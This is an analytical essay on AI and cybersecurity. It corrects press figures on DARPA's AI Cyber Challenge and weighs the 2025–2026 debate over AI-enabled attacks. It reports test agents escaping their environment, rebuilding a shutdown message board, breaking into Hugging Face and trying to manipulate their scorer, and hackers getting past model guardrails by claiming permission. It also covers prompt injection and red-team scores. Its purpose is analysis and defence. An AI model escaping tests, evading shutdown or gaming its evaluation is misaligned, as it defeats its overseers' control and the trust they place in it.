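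Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the security company Trail of Bits scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to stability. For example, Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped both Trail of Bits and Theori partway through. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a system that reliably applied fairly basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

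### What the AIxCC figures count

Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, reported that the finalists found 77% of the 70 planted bugs and "patched 61% of them". The 61% is a share of all 70 bugs, not just those the teams found. Carney's slides from the awards ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show that the teams found 54 bugs and patched 43.

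DARPA later determined that there had been only 63 planted bugs, so Sabin's percentages, which were correct on the day, are now too low:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), describes the 68% in one place as a share of the bugs "identified", but that share is 80% by DARPA's own counts.

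These figures pool the teams' results, so a bug counts as found if any of the seven systems found it. A hospital that installed only one system would find fewer bugs. Sabin presented the rise from 37% as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The teams had better models by the final, but they also had another year of engineering, a different set of projects and more control over their budgets and computers. However, the semifinal figure pooled nearly 40 systems rather than seven, which makes the improvement more impressive.

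The 45 minutes is the average time to produce a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. Axios called the $152 the average cost of a "competition task" and contrasted it with what security teams pay now. But in Carney's slides it is the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report or a correct match. Fixing a bug takes at least two of these successes.

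The teams spent $359,000. If the $152 is that total divided by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 successes. But seven teams with perfect records on the planted bugs would have had only about 1,400, so the count probably includes repeats. One system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single bug. The average cost depends heavily on what is counted. Dividing the same total by the 43 patched bugs gives about $8,300 each, but that overstates the cost because several teams often worked on the same bug and some of the money went into finding real bugs rather than planted ones.

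Axios' figure for the AI companies' support also looks wrong. Sabin wrote that four companies each gave participants more than $1 million in credits for their models. According to DARPA, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 for the final, a total of just over $1 million.

### Planted bugs and real ones

Organizers plant bugs so that they can report what percentage was found, since nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains. But planted bugs can be easier to find. Code changes with a planted bug were at most about 1,400 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. Every scored project also came with ready-made test programs for fuzzing, and the organizers excluded five projects from the scoring because they had none. A few bugs resembled CTF puzzles. They were backdoors with the word "flag" in them, and a patch only had to delete them. Zhang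 and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted bugs with ordinary fuzzing.

The technology may also have been capable of more than the contest showed. Some systems crashed or ran out of disk space. Others discarded valid proofs because they ran each input only once, and one of the bugs appeared only on the second run. Better engineering would fix many of these failures.

Patches are harder to judge than proofs, because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the bug. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write patches for the same bugs. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every automatic check. Some ended an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing its cause. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave it the wrong colors at the edges. The two top teams did better, though 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

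The real bugs avoid the problem of artificial difficulty. Sabin reported "18 real-world vulnerabilities", but that figure was provisional, and later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27. Not all of them were security problems, as some fell outside what the project's developers consider a threat, and Google's free fuzzing service had already found one. Woeste, who works for the nonprofit that coordinated these checks, calls many of the findings valid.

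### Use of the tools after the contest

Sabin opened the story by describing the tools as "already freely available for companies to deploy" and named water systems, rural hospitals and local governments as places that could use the help. Sabin also warned that organizations would have to be willing to use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) later found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven released systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams" because each depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed.

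Their answer was OSS-CRS, a framework that lets such systems run elsewhere and work together. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted it in April 2026. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. According to Woeste, nine of these have fixes and developers have confirmed eight more. Another finalist, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and developers have patched 36. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) still wants people to check the results, because the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed the automatic tests.

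The tools are in use and fix real software, but in these examples the teams that built them also run them. Hospitals and water systems benefit indirectly, if they run the repaired programs and install the updates. That helps, but it is less than the "lifeline" in Sabin's headline. Newer models may also make the 2025 systems obsolete before many outsiders adopt them. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger LLMs to allow simpler designs, though they think combining LLMs with older tools such as fuzzing will remain useful.

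## The 2025 dispute over AI-enabled attacks and what Black Hat 2026 showed

By the end of DEF CON 2025, Claude had beaten most student hackers but solved nothing in contests for experts, and seven teams were releasing AI tools that repair software. The security industry disagreed about what such results meant for real attacks. In the newsletter of 12 August 2025, Sabin described two camps and the risks of misjudging attackers' progress with AI. A company that underestimated it could be among the first victims of a new wave of attacks, while one that overestimated it could spend millions of dollars preparing for the wrong thing.

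### The two camps

The first camp believed defenders still had the advantage. It argued that criminals lacked the money and computing power to build AI tools, and that LLMs had clear limits as attackers. Michael Sikorski, chief technology officer of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued that anyone who runs a series of AI agents has to pay the cloud bills. Many of the agents' attempts fail, and every attempt uses computing time, so an attack could easily cost more than it brought in.

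Sabin's example of the models' limits fits this case less well. Models were poor at recognizing when someone was abusing a legitimate tool, which is a judgment defenders have to make, so the weakness would hamper defensive AI at least as much.

The second camp thought criminals were already using open-source LLMs to look for vulnerable devices, find unknown bugs and write malware, and that they would quickly get better at it. Shane Caldwell, a research engineer at Dreadnode, which uses AI to test its clients' systems, told Sabin that many attackers could now run such models entirely on their own machines. This weakens the argument about cloud bills, and it means no AI company can refuse the attackers' requests or close their accounts. Sabin added that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, had made such tools cheaper to train.

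Hackers had traditionally used one known vulnerability against dozens of organizations. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, said that with AI they could study each company and devise a new attack for it, so that "everybody becomes patient zero". He predicted that by the next year, incident responders would increasingly face attacks they had never seen before.

Not everyone belonged to just one camp. Sikorski, for instance, also expected hackers who had broken into a company to turn its own AI agents against it. According to Sabin, the camps disagreed mainly about how much generative AI would improve within a year.

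### The evidence in the same newsletter

The issue contained two test results that seemed relevant to the dispute, and both need correcting. One was that Microsoft's Project Ire could detect "only 24%" of malicious files. The figure was 26%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and it came from files that automated systems had been unable to classify and that were awaiting expert review. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* also reports that the prototype caught 83% of the malicious files in a test on Windows drivers. The lower figure therefore reflects the tool's performance on files that were hard to classify and doesn't measure what defensive AI could do in general.

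The other result was the 89% failure rate for GPT-5. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) gives overall scores of 11 for GPT-5 and 29 for GPT-4o without instructions. Axios evidently subtracted these from 100 to get 89% and 71%. The older model was therefore GPT-4o, and "mini reasoning model" was a mistake. Axios also wrote that ChatGPT had failed the tests, but ChatGPT comes with OpenAI's instructions and filters.

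| Instructions given to the model | GPT-5, overall | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-5, security | GPT-4o, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 | 2 | 82 |
| Basic safety prompt | 57 | 81 | 43 | 52 |
| SPLX's own prompt | 55 | 97 | 55 | 94 |

A basic safety prompt raised GPT-5's score from 11 to 57, so the 89% is a poor guide to how a company's finished chatbot would behave. The figure also partly reflects SPLX's tests of "business alignment", such as whether a model would promote a competitor, which have little to do with hacking. Both bare models scored almost zero on these tests, but they had little chance of doing better because they had no prompt specifying which company they represented.

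GPT-4o scored higher overall than GPT-5 in every setup, which counts against OpenAI's reply that GPT-5 performed on par with its predecessors. But the scores are odd enough to treat with caution. Adding safety instructions lowered GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52. GPT-5 did slightly worse overall with SPLX's own prompt than with the basic one, although SPLX wrote in its summary that its prompt made GPT-5 "enterprise-grade". SPLX sells red teaming, improved prompts and filters, and ends its report by inviting readers to book a free scan. Sabin called it an AI security startup without mentioning what it sells. SPLX ran a fixed set of prompts and reported a score, which Cattell complains people now call red teaming.

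### Guardrails and skill

A year later, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, provided better evidence on whether guardrails stop actual criminals. It collected records of what hackers had typed into AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, and then accidentally left exposed online. Axios reported the findings in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, another exclusive based on an early look at a company's research.

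The models' guardrails did little to stop hackers. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that hackers mostly needed no clever technique and just told the model they had permission. One hacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one. In another case, a model objected to helping someone run denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, but the attack tools already existed by then. Biasini told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because professional security testers make the same requests.

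This evidence gave more support to the first camp's belief that models had limits. Talos found that skilled hackers built sophisticated tools with AI, while novices produced things that worked but could not develop them much further. But someone with modest skills could still do damage. A French-speaking hacker, whom Cisco took for a novice or intermediate software developer, used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 computers for one well-known flaw. It collected passwords and source code from 54 of them, a success rate of 0.6%, which may be enough when software does the scanning.

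These logs come from hackers who carelessly exposed them, so the most capable groups are probably missing. Talos also studied records left by cloud-based tools, which are much less likely to include someone running a model privately on their own machine. That may explain why Axios reported that the hackers used mostly closed models, even though Caldwell emphasized open ones.

### Who pays for the computing power

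Attackers can avoid paying the cloud bills themselves, though Sikorski was right that someone has to pay them. At Black Hat in August 2026, Axios reported that hackers were increasingly buying and reselling stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said the practice dated from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and let hackers pass their costs on to the companies they were hacking. Using a stolen account also makes hackers somewhat harder to notice, because security staff expect AI agents to be active at odd hours.

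Axios illustrated the trend with two figures from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. The first was an 89% rise in attacks using AI. Axios attributed it to a report CrowdStrike had published that week, but CrowdStrike (2026) had already put the same figure in the headline of a February announcement about its annual report on 2025. The figure therefore probably describes 2025 rather than the months before Black Hat.

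Axios also did not say how many attacks there were before the rise. According to CrowdStrike's August report, cited in eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, intrusions of all kinds rose by only about 4% in a year. Either attacks with AI were still a small part of the total, or many of them came from groups that would have attacked anyway and had started using AI.

The second figure, nearly 200,000 requests to an AI service in two minutes, is more than 1,600 a second. SiliconANGLE reports that an attacker sent them in May 2026, after gaining administrator rights in a company's cloud account and access to the models there. The requests continued at this rate until the service began limiting them. The figure counts requests sent, and the service may have answered far fewer.

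The cost to victims is clearer. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Google and Mandiant sell security services too, but a bill is easier to verify than a count of attacks "using AI".

Caldwell's point about open models has also held up. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z, describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2026. One person used a few hundred AI agents to attack software that schools and offices use to manage printing. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download. They first broke in within four hours, and once the full campaign started, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security company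 GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

The claim that criminals lacked the means to use AI has therefore proved wrong, because some steal computing power and others need less of it than the first camp assumed. In November 2026 Sam Rubin, Sikorski's colleague and a senior vice president at Unit 42, told Axios that open-weight models were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities".

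Sikorski's forecast about companies' own AI agents was partly right. CrowdStrike said in February that attackers had fed malicious prompts to AI tools at more than 90 organizations. This is prompt injection against a victim's own systems, much as he expected, although some of it may have happened before August 2025. Attackers who steal an account to use its computing power get a model but not necessarily an agent with access to the company's files, so these thefts may not fit his forecast.

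### OpenAI's talk at Black Hat 2026

Four months after Sabin described the two camps, models still needed a lot of human help. In December 2025, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* called fully autonomous attacks "out of reach". Chinese government hackers had used Claude to break into organizations, but only after tricking it into treating the work as a routine security test. Progress was already quick, however, and an agent called Artemis had beaten nine of ten human researchers at finding bugs in a Stanford University network.

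In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton described the incident at Black Hat on 5 August. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. They got out of the test environment, exchanged notes on a message board they had set up, and searched other organizations' systems for the answers. OpenAI discovered the board in early July and shut it down, but the agents rebuilt it within days.

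SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) quotes Wallace as saying "fully automated offensive attacks are real now". It also says Wallace called the incident a "watershed moment", but Axios attributes that remark to Dalton.

The break-in showed that models could carry out an attack by themselves. It was weaker evidence of what criminals could do, because they did not have the same models. At least one of the models was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and Biasini points out that the company had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for the test.

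On 1 September, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that study the risks of AI, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents. They found that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Sabin that focusing only on more secure test environments was a "losing battle", because the agents would be much more capable in six months.

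In this story's "Reality check," Sabin points out a real limitation of the investigation. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to get through more than 70,000 messages and files. They didn't believe that this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't.

Dalton also told the Black Hat audience to expect attackers to use groups of agents in the same way "in the near future". The forecast came true almost immediately. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes Artex and Cairn, two free programs that coordinate AI agents. A hacker supplies a target and a goal, and the agents plan the attack, share what they find and change their approach when something fails. According to Palo Alto Networks, Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September,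 so some of these operations may already have been under way when Dalton spoke.

CrowdStrike saw a group use Artex to target more than 200 organizations in 11 days, though Sabin does not report how many the group breached. Most of the figures in the story come from companies that sell security or cloud services. An exception is the FBI's warning that some attacks with Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

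### New attacks or faster ones

Watters expected attacks to become both faster and stranger. They have become faster, but most of the attacks in Sabin's later stories are ordinary, which is the main subject of her report of 3 October 2026. OpenAI had just told more than 100 organizations that its agents might have accessed their systems during tests. Jack Cable, who helped investigate a separate set of incidents involving government websites, described the hacks to Sabin as "quite rudimentary". Michael Morgenstern, a partner at the consulting firm DayBlink, told her that none of the attacks were new, but that one person with AI could now run them at scale.

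Those agents had strayed during tests and were not criminals' agents, so the comparison with Watters's forecast is indirect. But the campaign against printing software also fits Morgenstern's description. Its agents used two flaws that had been public for four days to attack hundreds of organizations at once. This was a much faster version of the older pattern, which Watters thought would give way to attacks designed for each victim.

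Attackers now exploit flaws so soon after their discovery that the distinction matters less than it did. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, four days before their public disclosure. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of it. To an incident responder, an attack on an unannounced flaw may well look like something "we've never seen", even if the technique is old. Watters was right about the speed and the surprise, but there is little sign so far that tailored attacks have replaced mass ones.

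New kinds of attack would require new defensive methods, but Cable told Sabin that defenders already know how to prevent most of the kinds of weakness that AI models exploit. Patching known flaws, replacing leaked passwords and limiting access therefore still help. By 18 November, Sabin was writing that security teams "may need to fundamentally change their defenses" to keep up. The two stories are compatible if defenders mainly need to act faster, since patching is the right method but a company that does it once a month can still be too late.

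### The forecasts that remain open

The second camp was right about the question that divided them, as models improved a great deal within the year. It is harder to judge whether defenders have lost the upper hand. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin in November 2026 that incident response firms worldwide were stretched to capacity and that some were turning away cases. He also said that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which can make them easier to detect. Defenders benefit from this only if they respond before the attack succeeds.

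CrowdStrike reported only a 4% rise in intrusions, but it published that figure before the wave of attacks with Artex and Cairn. Nobody has a comparable count of the attacks that defensive AI prevented. Sabin's November story also lists a week of outages at large companies and government agencies, and malware on about 178 major websites, without clear evidence that AI caused any of it, so some of the strain on defenders may be unrelated to AI.

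Two other predictions are hard to test firmly because neither speaker gave a date. At DEF CON in 2025, a member of Anthropic's red team said that Claude would "soon" work at the level of a senior security researcher. OpenAI's agents have since found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, which is a large part of that job, but the prediction was about Claude. At Black Hat a year later, Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, told Axios that the misuse of companies' AI accounts would become "the No. 1 attack vector", and added that it was still early days.
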